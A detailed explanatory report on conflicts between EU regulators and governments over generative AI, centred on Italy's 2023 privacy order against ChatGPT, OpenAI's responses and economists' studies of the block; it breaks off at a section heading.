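# Public clashes between regulators and governments over generative AI, and how developers responded

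## Who can stop a generative AI product, and what a developer can do about it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Meta that build and release these products, train the underlying models on very large collections of text and pictures. Much of this material is copied from the public internet, and it includes facts about living people. Users then type in more facts about themselves. Generative AI therefore falls under privacy laws written before it existed, and competition and consumer law apply to its developers as they do to any other business.

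Since 2023, several of the authorities that enforce these laws have taken public positions on generative AI that their own governments opposed. The most familiar case is in Italy, where the privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the order disproportionate. Most accounts of such episodes don't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the dispute over it. A developer that changes its product afterwards may be obeying the regulator and ignoring the minister. Separating the two effects requires knowing what the authorities can order, what governments can do to the authorities, and what choices a developer has.

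### What the authorities may order

The EU's privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. In each country, an independent public body called a data protection authority enforces it, such as the Garante in Italy or the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Ireland. Article 58, which Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, reproduces in full in *Chapter VI*, lists these authorities' powers. An authority can demand information and enter premises. It can warn a company before it starts processing data, reprimand it afterwards, order it to comply in a specified way by a specified date, order it to erase data, or ban processing temporarily or permanently.

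The GDPR does not give regulators the power to take a chatbot off the market as such, but a ban on processing personal data has much the same effect. "Processing" covers almost anything a company does with that data, from collecting it to training a model on it, and a chatbot cannot serve a user in Rome without handling that user's account details and messages. *Cease processing orders under the GDPR*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that such orders may hurt a company at least as much as a fine.

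Under Article 83 of the GDPR, a company that breaks the basic principles of processing, violates people's rights over their data or ignores an authority's order risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The 20 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below 500 million euros, while a developer with a turnover of 10 billion could be fined up to 400 million. For breaches of lesser duties, such as the duty to report a data leak, the maximum is 10 million euros or 2%, again whichever is higher. When setting a fine, the authority must consider how far the company cooperated, what it did to limit the damage, and whether it obeyed earlier orders on the same subject. A developer that complies quickly with a stop order therefore has a stronger case for a smaller fine.

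Directive (EU) 2019/1 requires EU member states to let their competition authorities order a company to end an infringement, impose interim measures in urgent cases, and levy fines whose maximum is at least 10% of worldwide turnover. Their likely targets are mergers, exclusive contracts, and dominant companies tying their own AI assistants to products that people already use. Their orders are more likely to change a contract or a default setting than the model itself. Consumer authorities deal with misleading claims and unfair terms. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, they can order a trader to stop and, if nothing else works and consumers risk serious harm, restrict access to a website.

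### Why ministers cannot simply overrule them

Article 52 of the GDPR requires a data protection authority to act "with complete independence" and bars its members from seeking or taking instructions from anybody. Under Article 53, a parliament, a government, a head of state or an independent body may appoint the members, but they can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Article 54 sets a minimum term of four years.

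Data protection authorities need to be independent of government because governments hold personal data too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2010), which oversees the EU's own institutions, made this point when the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany over state supervision of its data protection authorities. Germany had argued that this supervision only ensured that the authorities acted legally. The Court held that an authority must be independent of government, since the government may itself be an interested party. Peers (2014), a scholar of EU law, discusses that ruling alongside one against Hungary and one against Austria, whose authority was formally part of the civil service and so could appear partial.

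The Hungarian case shows the limits of the protection, because a government willing to break the rule could get most of what it wanted before a court stopped it. András Jóri became data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term and investigated the government's own practices. According to Privacy Laws & Business's *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, the government then proposed a new data protection law, the legislature adopted it in July 2011, and Jóri's office closed at the end of that year to make way for a new authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April 2014 that Hungary had infringed EU law by cutting his term short, according to the press release on its *Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary* (2014), but the term would have ended that year anyway.

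Governments can also influence regulators lawfully. A government that appoints a regulator's members can choose more sympathetic ones when a term ends. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to have adequate staff and money but sets no figure, and it lets an authority's budget form part of the state's, so a tight budget is hard to challenge. Governments may not give these authorities policy instructions, but Directive 2019/1 lets them issue general policy rules to competition authorities, as long as the rules do not concern a particular case. Consumer authorities often have the least protection. France's, for example, is a department of the economy ministry. Outside the EU, British ministers appoint the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority and send it a "strategic steer", while the US president nominates the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), subject to the Senate's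 consent.

New legislation is the strongest tool, but privacy law has to be changed at EU level because a national parliament cannot repeal the GDPR. The European Commission can propose changes, which take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt them. Any minister can also criticise an order in public, but this has no legal effect on the order.

Political scientists disagree about how much governments' formal controls over regulators matter in practice. Giandomenico Majone argued that governments create independent regulators to make their promises credible to investors, and that a government loses this benefit if it bullies its regulator. Mark Thatcher's 2005 study of regulators in Britain, France, Germany and Italy, *The Third Force?*, found that elected politicians made little use of their formal controls, which fits that account. But in 1983 Barry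 Weingast and Mark Moran argued from the FTC's record that a regulator can follow the wishes of its overseers in Congress without visible intervention, because its staff know what would happen if it did not. If that holds for AI, open disagreements are the cases where quiet influence failed, and a country without any may have a regulator that already defers to its government.

### What counts as a clash

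In the rest of this report, a clash is an authority's public position or order on generative AI that its own government publicly opposes or acts to reverse. "Own government" means the executive of the authority's state or, for EU-level bodies, the European Commission. The main EU-level body here is the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national data protection authorities agree on common positions.

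The definition covers both opposing an order, as when a minister complains on social media, and acting to reverse it, as when a cabinet drafts a bill to remove the authority's power. A developer has much more reason to adjust its plans to the bill than to the complaint. One member of a coalition may also object while the prime minister says nothing, so each case needs a note of who objected and in what capacity.

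Several related disputes do not count as clashes here. When the US government protests about a European fine on an American company, the conflict is between two governments, and the authority that imposed the fine may have its own government's full support. A disagreement between the Irish and Italian data protection authorities is between regulators. Courts that annul orders and opposition parties that denounce them are not part of the executive. When the European Commission itself enforces a law against a developer, the regulator and the executive are the same body. Private pressure that never became public is also excluded, because nobody can date it. Orders that drew no objection from the government are not clashes either, but they are needed for comparison.

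### The one-stop-shop

Article 55 of the GDPR gives each authority power on the territory of its own state. Taken alone, this rule would leave a company that serves the whole European Economic Area (EEA, the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) answering to an authority in every country. The one-stop-shop in Article 56 replaces that with a single lead authority. It works like this:

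1. The authorities establish whether the processing crosses borders. It does if the company has establishments in several EEA countries and processes data in the context of their activities, or if it has one establishment whose processing substantially affects people in more than one country. A chatbot on offer across Europe will usually qualify.
2. They check that the company has an establishment in the EEA at all, meaning a real and stable presence. A local representative is not enough. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023), a company without an establishment must deal with the authority of every member state in which it is active.
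3. They look for the main establishment, which is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to put those decisions into effect, that office counts instead.
4. The authority of that country becomes the lead authority and the company's only point of contact. It investigates and drafts a decision. Authorities elsewhere count as "concerned" if the company has an office on their territory, if the processing substantially affects their residents, or if they have received a complaint.
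5. The concerned authorities comment on the draft. If they object and the lead authority does not give way, the EDPB settles the matter with a binding decision.

The lead authority therefore drafts the decision but does not have the final say. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its *Judgment in Case C-645/19 Facebook Ireland and Others* (2021), a relevant and reasoned objection from another authority blocks the draft, at least for a time.

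Three exceptions let other authorities act. A case that concerns only an establishment in one country, or substantially affects people only there, can stay with that country's authority, although the lead authority has three weeks to claim it. The lead authority may also decline a case. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may immediately adopt provisional measures, which apply only on its own territory and last at most three months. To make them final, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority.

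Hamburg's data protection commissioner used this urgency procedure in May 2021 to ban Facebook from processing German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, even though the Irish DPC was the lead authority, according to a note on JD Supra. That July, the EDPB declined to order final measures. The procedure thus lets a regulator bypass the lead authority, but only for a short time.

A company's main establishment determines which regulator takes the lead, and the company makes the first claim about which office that is. The EDPB's guidelines require the company to prove that claim with more than its own statements. They still allowed a developer that takes all its decisions in California to have a main establishment, saying it "should designate" a European establishment with the authority to implement decisions and enough assets to bear liability for them. The EDPB's *Opinion 04/2024 on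 the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) is stricter, concluding that a company that takes its decisions outside the EU has no main establishment and that the one-stop-shop should not apply. In support, the Board cited the Commission's original proposal, which would have allowed a main establishment even where nobody took the decisions in the EU. Legislators deleted that passage.

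The opinion does not address companies with a single establishment in the EU, though Article 56 entitles them to a lead authority too. On a literal reading, a developer with one European subsidiary can therefore qualify for the one-stop-shop more easily than a developer with five.

A company can also move to another country while a case is under way. The EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) concludes that the lead role can pass to another country's authority until the first one reaches a final decision. The same applies when a company with no establishment in Europe creates one during the case. The new lead authority takes over pending proceedings and can use the evidence already gathered. To guard against forum shopping and "forum 'hopping'", the Board requires the move to be real, lasting and proven. A Rome court relied on this opinion in March 2026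 when it annulled the Garante's fine on OpenAI, whose Irish subsidiary had gained recognition as its EU establishment partway through the case.

### Thirty authorities or one

A small calculation shows why a developer cares about this. Suppose that each of 30 national authorities has a 5% chance of acting against a new product in its first year, and that their decisions are independent of one another. The chance that a given authority does nothing is 0.95, and the chance that all 30 do nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.21. So the chance that at least one acts is

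1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79,

or 79%. With one lead authority that has the same 5% inclination, it is 5%. To bring the risk from 30 separate authorities down to that level, each would need a chance of acting of about 0.17%.

The drop from 79% to 5% overstates the advantage of the one-stop-shop, because a national authority's order stops a product in one country, while a lead authority's decision covers the whole area. If all 30 countries are the same size, a developer can expect to lose 5% of the European market under either system. With separate national authorities, it will very probably lose a small part of the market. With the one-stop-shop, it will probably lose nothing, but occasionally it will lose the whole market. A developer would still prefer the one-stop-shop if the first order anywhere causes most of the damage, by frightening business customers or giving other regulators a model to copy.

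That last possibility makes the independence assumption too simple. The authorities enforce the same law, sit on the same board and read about the same data leaks. Suppose that an alarming event occurs in one year out of ten, and that each authority has a 32% chance of acting in such a year and a 2% chance in a quiet one. Each authority's average chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one acts falls to about 51%, because the actions are now concentrated in the alarming years. If the authorities always acted together, it would fall to 5%.

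Differences between authorities have the opposite effect. If one of the 30 has an even chance of acting and the other 29 each have a chance of about 3.4%, the average is again 5%, but the chance of at least one action is 82%. A single zealous authority matters a great deal when every authority can act on its own, but much less under a lead authority, where it can object or invoke urgency but cannot run the case. The 5% figure for the lead authority is too low because it leaves out those two routes.

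### What a developer can do

A developer that receives an order, or expects one, can comply, delay, withdraw, go to court, lobby, or arrange to have a different regulator. Research on regulation gives some guidance about when to expect each response, though nearly all of it predates generative AI.

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains that companies sometimes apply a strict market's rules to all their customers, when treating markets differently would cost more than following the strict rule everywhere. A generative AI developer can add an age check for one country, or block that country, fairly cheaply, but keeping a second model trained without that country's data is expensive. Developers would therefore probably make local changes to the service, but either change their training data for all markets or strongly resist changing it.

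A developer that delays its launch loses early customers but learns more about what the regulator will accept. In theory, a clash between the regulator and the government could favor either waiting or launching. When a government attacks its own regulator, the developer has a reason to wait, because the rule may not survive, and a reason to launch, because the attack signals that the developer has allies in government.

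Discussions of withdrawal usually start with Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which argues that customers or members who can credibly leave have more say when they choose to stay. Applied to developers, this predicts that they will withdraw, or threaten to, mainly from small markets whose governments want the product back. Such withdrawals are hard to recognise because a developer that blocks a country after an order to stop processing data is simply complying. A withdrawal shows a separate choice only if no order required it or if it outlasts the order.

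Article 78 of the GDPR gives any company the right to challenge a binding decision in the courts of the authority's own state. Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that litigants who expect many similar cases will fight for a favourable rule even when the sum at stake doesn't justify it. Large developers fit that description. Developers can also put off paying a fine until a judge rules, but they lose customers every day a product is blocked, so lawsuits should follow fines more often than stop orders. A minister's support should matter little in court, since judges are independent too.

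A clash between a regulator and the government should affect lobbying more than a developer's other responses. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), described how groups that lose in one institution take their case to a friendlier one. A minister who has publicly attacked the regulator is an obvious person for the developer to lobby. Lobbying is also the response that outsiders see least, and it can come before the clash, because the minister may have spoken out after hearing from the developer.

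A developer that changes its regulator is forum shopping, which means arranging its affairs so that a preferred regulator or court handles its case. The classic argument about this comes from American company law. In 1974 William Cary wrote that states, especially Delaware, competed for company registrations by relaxing their rules, and he called the result a race to the bottom. Other scholars replied that competition might improve the law, because investors would avoid companies registered under bad law. If Cary's argument applies to privacy, developers will gather in the country with the mildest privacy authority, and that country, which gains jobs and taxes, will be slow to make the authority stricter.

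The EDPB's guidelines say the GDPR does not let companies choose their regulator. That is true of companies with sham establishments but much less so of those with real ones, because nothing in the rules prevents a company from opening a genuine office, with real decision-makers, in the country whose regulator it prefers. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises AI providers to treat the choice of country as "a strategic lever for risk management".

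Companies also have a legitimate reason to want a single regulator. The CCIA, a technology industry association, argued in *EU Court Backs Data Protection Enforcement Consistency* that parallel proceedings weaken legal certainty and raise costs, and that nobody should be judged twice for the same practice. Developers seeking only certainty and developers seeking leniency will both open an office in Dublin, so the office alone isn't evidence of motive. The timing of the move and where the company actually makes its decisions are better evidence. Government support in the regulator's country should, if anything, make the move less urgent, because the developer has less to escape from.

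### How to tell an order from a quarrel

Three tests recur in the cases that follow. The simplest is whether the developer's response came after the clash, since an order, a minister's criticism and a developer's announcement may all fall within the same fortnight. If a product change was ready before the minister spoke, the criticism almost certainly did not cause it, unless the developer knew of the criticism in advance. A change that came after the criticism proves little, because it also came after the order and may have been a response to that.

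The next check is where the change took effect. A developer's reaction to a clash in Italy should be confined to Italy, or at least be strongest there. A change that appears everywhere on the same day more likely comes from a worldwide release plan. Bradford's argument weakens this test somewhat, because a developer may extend a local concession to everyone when that is cheaper. The test works best for things a company can easily turn on or off by country, such as access to a chatbot, and worst for changes to a model.

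Neither check separates the effect of the order from the effect of the government's disagreement with it. That requires comparing how developers responded when the government objected with how they responded when it did not. Suppose an order that the government accepted delayed a launch by four months, and a similar order that it attacked delayed one by six. The estimated effect of the disagreement would be the extra two months. Finding similar orders is difficult because governments are more likely to object to harsh orders and to orders against popular products, and either harshness or popularity could lengthen a delay even if the government did not object. There are too few clashes on record to correct for this statistically, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how closely the paired cases match in developer, kind of order, and legal position under the one-stop-shop.

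## A case report on Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the inquiry.

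On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. He gave four grounds:

1. OpenAI did not properly inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with that data.
2. It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
3. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
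4. Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own minimum age was 13.

The data breach prompted the inquiry, but none of these grounds concerns it. All four would have applied on the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

The order became public on 31 March. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that ChatGPT was still working in Italy that day and that Guido Scorza, one of the Garante's four board members, said OpenAI had to block access from Italy. VareseNews' *ChatGPT e privacy* (2023) reported that by that evening OpenAI had cut off Italian users and was refunding subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, although the Garante, not the government, had issued the order.

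The order restricted data processing but did not itself switch off ChatGPT. A source told Reuters (*Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators*, 2023) that the Garante had wanted to start a dialogue with OpenAI, not to ban the tool. But Il Foglio (2023) noted that the order in effect required OpenAI to make ChatGPT inaccessible from Italy, so OpenAI blocked access to comply, not by choice. Because OpenAI had no office in the EU, it had no lead authority there, and the Garante could act alone.

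### What Salvini said

Matteo Salvini, deputy prime minister, transport minister and leader of the League party, attacked the order on Sunday 2 April. On Instagram he called it disproportionate and hypocritical, saying that practically all online services raise privacy issues. He warned that it could harm Italian business and said he hoped for a rapid solution, as Maccioni and Pollina reported in *Italian minister says country’s ban on ChatGPT is excessive* (2023). The Garante declined to comment. Neowin's *Italian deputy Prime Minister calls ChatGPT block excessive* also quotes him as saying that Italians should not need a VPN, software that disguises a user's location, to get round a block as people in China do.

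He was milder two days later at the Foreign Press Association in Rome, and did not threaten to change the law. He said he respected the regulator's independence and hoped the European Commission would deal with the matter at EU level, according to Armellini and Anzolin. He still argued that Italy would fall behind its neighbours, because young people, companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work. If only one country out of 27 had acted, he said, either the other 26 were inattentive or there had been "too much zeal".

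Press coverage from those weeks quotes no other Italian minister for or against the order. The clash was mild because Salvini led one party in a coalition, his ministry had no responsibility for privacy, and the cabinet took no action.

### Whether the government could lift the order

The government had no power to lift the order. Il Foglio explained that Stanzione had acted alone under an emergency procedure, so the order would lapse unless the Garante's full board confirmed it within a month. The board could also withdraw or suspend it, and OpenAI could challenge it in the ordinary courts. Parliament, not the cabinet, elects the board's members, and those in office had begun seven-year terms in 2020.

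The cabinet's quickest tool was a decree-law, which takes effect at once but lapses unless parliament approves it within 60 days. Mario Draghi's government had used one in October 2021 to remove one of the Garante's powers over data processing in the public interest. That power came from Italian law, but the power to restrict OpenAI's processing comes from the GDPR, which a decree cannot override. A decree could have changed the Garante's organisation or budget, but replacing its members early would have conflicted with the EU court ruling against Hungary.

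### The conditions of 11 April and the return on 28 April

OpenAI offered on 3 April to meet the Garante, and its executives spoke to the board by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The board confirmed the order on 8 April. On 11 April it set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The other two, a plan for verifying ages and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

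OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April to say that it had met the seven conditions, and it restored access to ChatGPT in Italy the same day, as Fortune (2023) reported. Some press accounts wrongly give the date of return as 11 April. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release of 12 April, said that the service could return only after OpenAI had complied. The block lasted 28 days, long enough for economists to use it later to study productivity and how people got round it.

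### What OpenAI changed, and where

The table lists each demand with OpenAI's response. Its sources are the Garante's 2024 decision and the Garante's statement of 28 April 2023, which Paganini reproduced in *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands* (2023).

| The Garante's demand | OpenAI's response | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how training uses personal data | Published a notice for users and non-users | Europe and elsewhere |
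| 2. Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | Added an online form, open to non-users | Europe |
| 3. Let people correct false data about themselves, or erase it if correction is impossible | Offered erasure, and said that correction was not yet technically possible | Europe |
| 4. Show users the notice before sign-up and when they first return | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages, and added a "welcome back" page | "Welcome back" page: Italy only. Links: no stated limit |
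| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Cited legitimate interests instead | Legal basis under the GDPR, so Europe |
| 6. Let users opt out of training | Added an opt-out form | Europe |
| 7. Ask users their age | Asked new users for their date of birth and existing users to confirm their age | Confirmation button: Italy only. Date of birth: no stated limit |
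| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages, to take effect by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose a supplier in September | After ChatGPT's return |
| 9. Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Placed newspaper notices and gave an interview, without prior agreement | Italy, after ChatGPT's return |

OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis for training. This GDPR ground lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. The Garante had let OpenAI choose between this basis and consent, and reserved the right to examine the choice later. OpenAI therefore did not have to ask every user for permission, but it did have to let them object.

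Some of OpenAI's responses gave people little. According to ThePrint, non-users who wanted to opt out had to supply detailed personal information, including prompts showing that ChatGPT had processed their data. The age check relied on users telling the truth, and OpenAI admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said they had a parent's consent. This was looser than the seventh demand, which called for a filter to keep out minors, but it matched the eighth, which allowed minors over 13 to use the service with parental consent.

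The Garante had asked OpenAI to offer the objection and correction tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy. OpenAI offered them across Europe, which made sense because it faced the same law and further inquiries in neighbouring countries. The changes it made only in Italy were mainly connected with reopening the service there. None of the nine demands required OpenAI to retrain its models without Italians' data, which would have been more expensive.

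OpenAI had begun some of its privacy work before the order. It sent the Garante an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing starts. The assessment was dated 19 May 2023, but its first draft dated from 24 February. On 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that turned off chat history and kept those conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said the setting came from months of work and not from the Italian ban. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the worldwide release supports her account. The forms and notices that followed within 17 days of the Garante's list are much better evidence than this setting that the order changed the product.

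The two remaining demands caused more trouble. On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had completed the information campaign, citing an interview with Murati in *La Repubblica* and paid notices in that paper and *La Stampa*. The Garante objected strongly on 18 May because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, but in June the Garante said the plans fell below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo.

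On 31 May, OpenAI suggested five methods of age verification, including credit card checks and Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante let it choose. On 29 September, OpenAI chose Yoti, an outside company that would check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. The Garante had reserved the right to take urgent action but did not reimpose the block over either dispute. Its inquiry continued and led to the €15 million fine of November 2024, which has since been annulled.

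### Regulators that opened inquiries but ordered no block

Authorities in Spain, France, Germany and Poland examined ChatGPT under the same law but did not block it. In early April 2023 Spain's authority told Reuters that it had received no complaint about ChatGPT but did not rule out an investigation, and it opened one later that month. France's authority, the CNIL, received at least five complaints, and several German state authorities began inquiries, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Poland's authority followed in September, after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details about his life. By March 2026 none of these authorities had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

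A similar but milder dispute arose in Germany. The federal data protection commissioner told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Germany could follow Italy in blocking ChatGPT, while a government spokesman said a ban would not be necessary. No one had ordered a block in Germany, and the commissioner could not order one himself because state authorities supervise most private companies there.

The EDPB created a ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023. Orlando (2023), in a digest of new Italian law, describes the taskforce as a consequence of the Garante's order. Spain's authority had also asked the Board to discuss ChatGPT. Because no lead authority coordinated the cases, each national authority could reach its own conclusion. The taskforce let the authorities exchange information and use a common set of questions, but it could not issue orders or fines, and the national inquiries continued.

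The taskforce's report of May 2024 contained only preliminary views. The taskforce treated collecting training data, preparing it, training the model, handling prompts and answers, and further training on users' prompts as separate stages, because each needs its own legal justification. It also said that technical impossibility does not excuse a company from the GDPR's requirements. That is hard to reconcile with the compromise of April 2023, when the Garante let ChatGPT return although OpenAI said it could not correct false statements about people. By the time the report appeared, OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, and the taskforce noted that authorities should pass proceedings about continuing infringements to the new lead authority.

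Users in Spain, France, Germany and Poland received the opt-out forms without losing access to ChatGPT. OpenAI extended the changes across Europe at once, so these countries are no guide to what it would have done without the Italian order. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary argues that OpenAI would not have acted voluntarily, and credits both the inquiries and the block. That seems right for the forms and notices, which OpenAI introduced before the Italian deadline and described as answers to the Garante's demands. The argument is weaker for the worldwide chat history setting.

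### Did the minister shorten the block?

The sequence of events favours the simpler explanation, that OpenAI's compliance ended the block. The Garante set a deadline of 30 April, OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done what the Garante asked, and Italians regained access that day. Under the order's terms, the service could have returned a week earlier if OpenAI had been ready then. Salvini's criticism could have affected the length of the block only by changing the Garante's terms or how quickly OpenAI met them.

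The Garante's conduct in early April gives little sign that Salvini changed its terms. The board confirmed the order on 8 April, after Salvini had criticised it twice and OpenAI had asked for it to be lifted. The board could instead have let the order lapse by not confirming it, which would have ended the dispute without a public retreat. In its decision of 11 April, the Garante said it was offering to suspend the order because OpenAI was willing to take concrete measures.

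The way the Garante staged its demands is a better argument for his influence. The lack of an age check was one of the four original grounds for the order. But the Garante let ChatGPT return with a button to confirm age and a request for a date of birth, and gave OpenAI until the end of September for real verification. Had it insisted on a chosen verification method first, the block would have lasted until at least 29 September, or 182 days instead of 28. A regulator under political attack might well prefer the shorter block.

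But the Garante had other reasons to prefer dialogue. Its order of 30 March had already given OpenAI 20 days to explain how it was complying, so the Garante expected an exchange from the start. The source who told Reuters that dialogue was the aim spoke after Salvini's first attack, so that statement alone proves little. Italian researchers and entrepreneurs had also launched a petition to restore ChatGPT, as the Daily Dot reported. *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, by the legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023), treated the measure's proportionality and the lack of European coordination as key questions. Even if outside criticism did soften the terms, it would be hard to isolate Salvini's influence.

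He probably did not affect how quickly OpenAI acted either. OpenAI blocked Italian users before he spoke. It offered to meet the Garante the day after his first post, but that was also the first working day after the block. It lost users in a large market every day it stayed offline, and it negotiated without challenging the order in court. His remarks might have encouraged the company to hold out for easier terms, but it accepted the Garante's list and met the deadline two days early.

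### Who supervises AI in Italy now

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, required every member state to name authorities to enforce it. The Garante wanted that role, and in March 2024 Stanzione wrote to parliament and the government that his authority already had the necessary expertise and independence. In April 2024 the cabinet instead approved a bill that gave the main tasks to two government agencies, and parliament kept that choice in Law 132 of September 2025.

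Under the law, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) inspects systems on the market and can impose penalties. The Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. AgID and ACN both answer to the prime minister's office, so the government has a say over them that it lacks over the Garante.

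Governments often prefer agencies that they can direct, so this was not necessarily a delayed punishment for the ChatGPT order. Spain created a separate AI supervision agency in 2023 without any comparable public quarrel with its privacy authority. Law 132 also left the Garante's existing powers intact, so the regulator can still issue an order like the one of March 2023. The law requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, a rule close to one of the Garante's demands to OpenAI.

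## Natural experiments on the Italian block

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for 28 days in spring 2023, while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Economists used the block as a natural experiment, a study that relies on an outside event in place of random assignment. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain that the block suits this purpose because the order came without warning and the Garante acted for privacy reasons, not because of ChatGPT's effects on the Italian economy. If the Garante had acted because an industry was already suffering, researchers could not have separated the effect of the block from the trouble that caused it.

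### Comparing Italy with its neighbours

Researchers can estimate the block's effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Italians' output after 31 March and subtracts the change in countries without a block. A before-and-after comparison of Italy alone would include changes with other causes, such as Easter, which fell on 9 April that year. The difference between the two changes is the effect of the block, provided that Italian output would otherwise have changed by as much as output in the other countries. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so researchers check whether the countries moved together beforehand. They also repeat the calculation for a date when nothing happened, which should give a result near zero.

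The earliest study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used time-stamped records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared about 1,800 users in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France, mainly on whether a user published a release (a finished version of a program that others can install) on a given day. It compared the first Monday and Tuesday of the block with the same two days a week earlier. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of a release rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1.0 point in Italy. The 1.2-point difference amounts to a fall of about half, since the average chance was 2.4%.

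The paper's abstract describes this as a 50% fall in programmers' output, which is too broad. Three wider measures of activity showed no statistically significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation. By the Wednesday, the fall in releases had disappeared. One of the 16 estimates of the block's effect in the paper's main table is significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Roughly 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to only about 12 fewer people publishing a release each day.

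### Getting round the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that output recovered quickly because Italians had found ways around the block. They tested this with country-level data. Comparing Italy with only one or two neighbours is risky because any neighbour may have had unusual news that week, so synthetic control compares it with a weighted average of several countries. For example, suppose a mix of 60% Spain, 30% France and 10% Greece had matched Italy's daily VPN searches until the end of March. If the mix stood at 20 on an index from 0 to 100 on the first Monday of the block, and Italy stood at 72, the estimated effect would be 52 points.

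The mixture is invented, but Kreitmeir and Raschky did find an effect of 52 points for Monday 3 April. They used a more general version of the method, which estimates the trends that EU countries share and how strongly Italy follows each one. Over the working week, Italian searches for VPNs averaged about 21 points above the level estimated without the block, and the excess shrank each day. That fits people finding a way round the block and no longer needing to search.

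A search for a VPN doesn't show that anyone used one, so they also examined Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through volunteers' computers. Ordinary Tor use hardly changed, but use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points to the network, rose by roughly 10%. This is weak evidence that people were evading the block, because OpenAI itself was doing the blocking, and a bridge hides Tor use from the user's internet provider but not from the website.

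TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported an estimate by the VPN seller AtlasVPN that Italian VPN traffic had risen by 400%. The company's daily counts, published by S News, suggest that the figure refers to installations. Italians installed the ten leading VPN apps about 4,200 times a day in March, 9,300 times on the day of the block and about 21,000 times on 1 April. Over three days, there were about 37,000 more installations than usual. AtlasVPN stood to benefit from the headline, and nobody measured how many of these people then reached ChatGPT.

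Getting around the block was probably easier at home than at work. Many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so an employee who obeyed the rules lost access to ChatGPT for the month, while a freelance programmer could regain it the same evening.

Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, tried to measure the block's effect on internet access, but the study's design is unsound. It uses the wrong start and end dates for the block (27 March and 11 April) and has no comparison country. It also relies on a general test for interference by internet providers, which would not detect a company turning away visitors from its own website.

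### Larger samples

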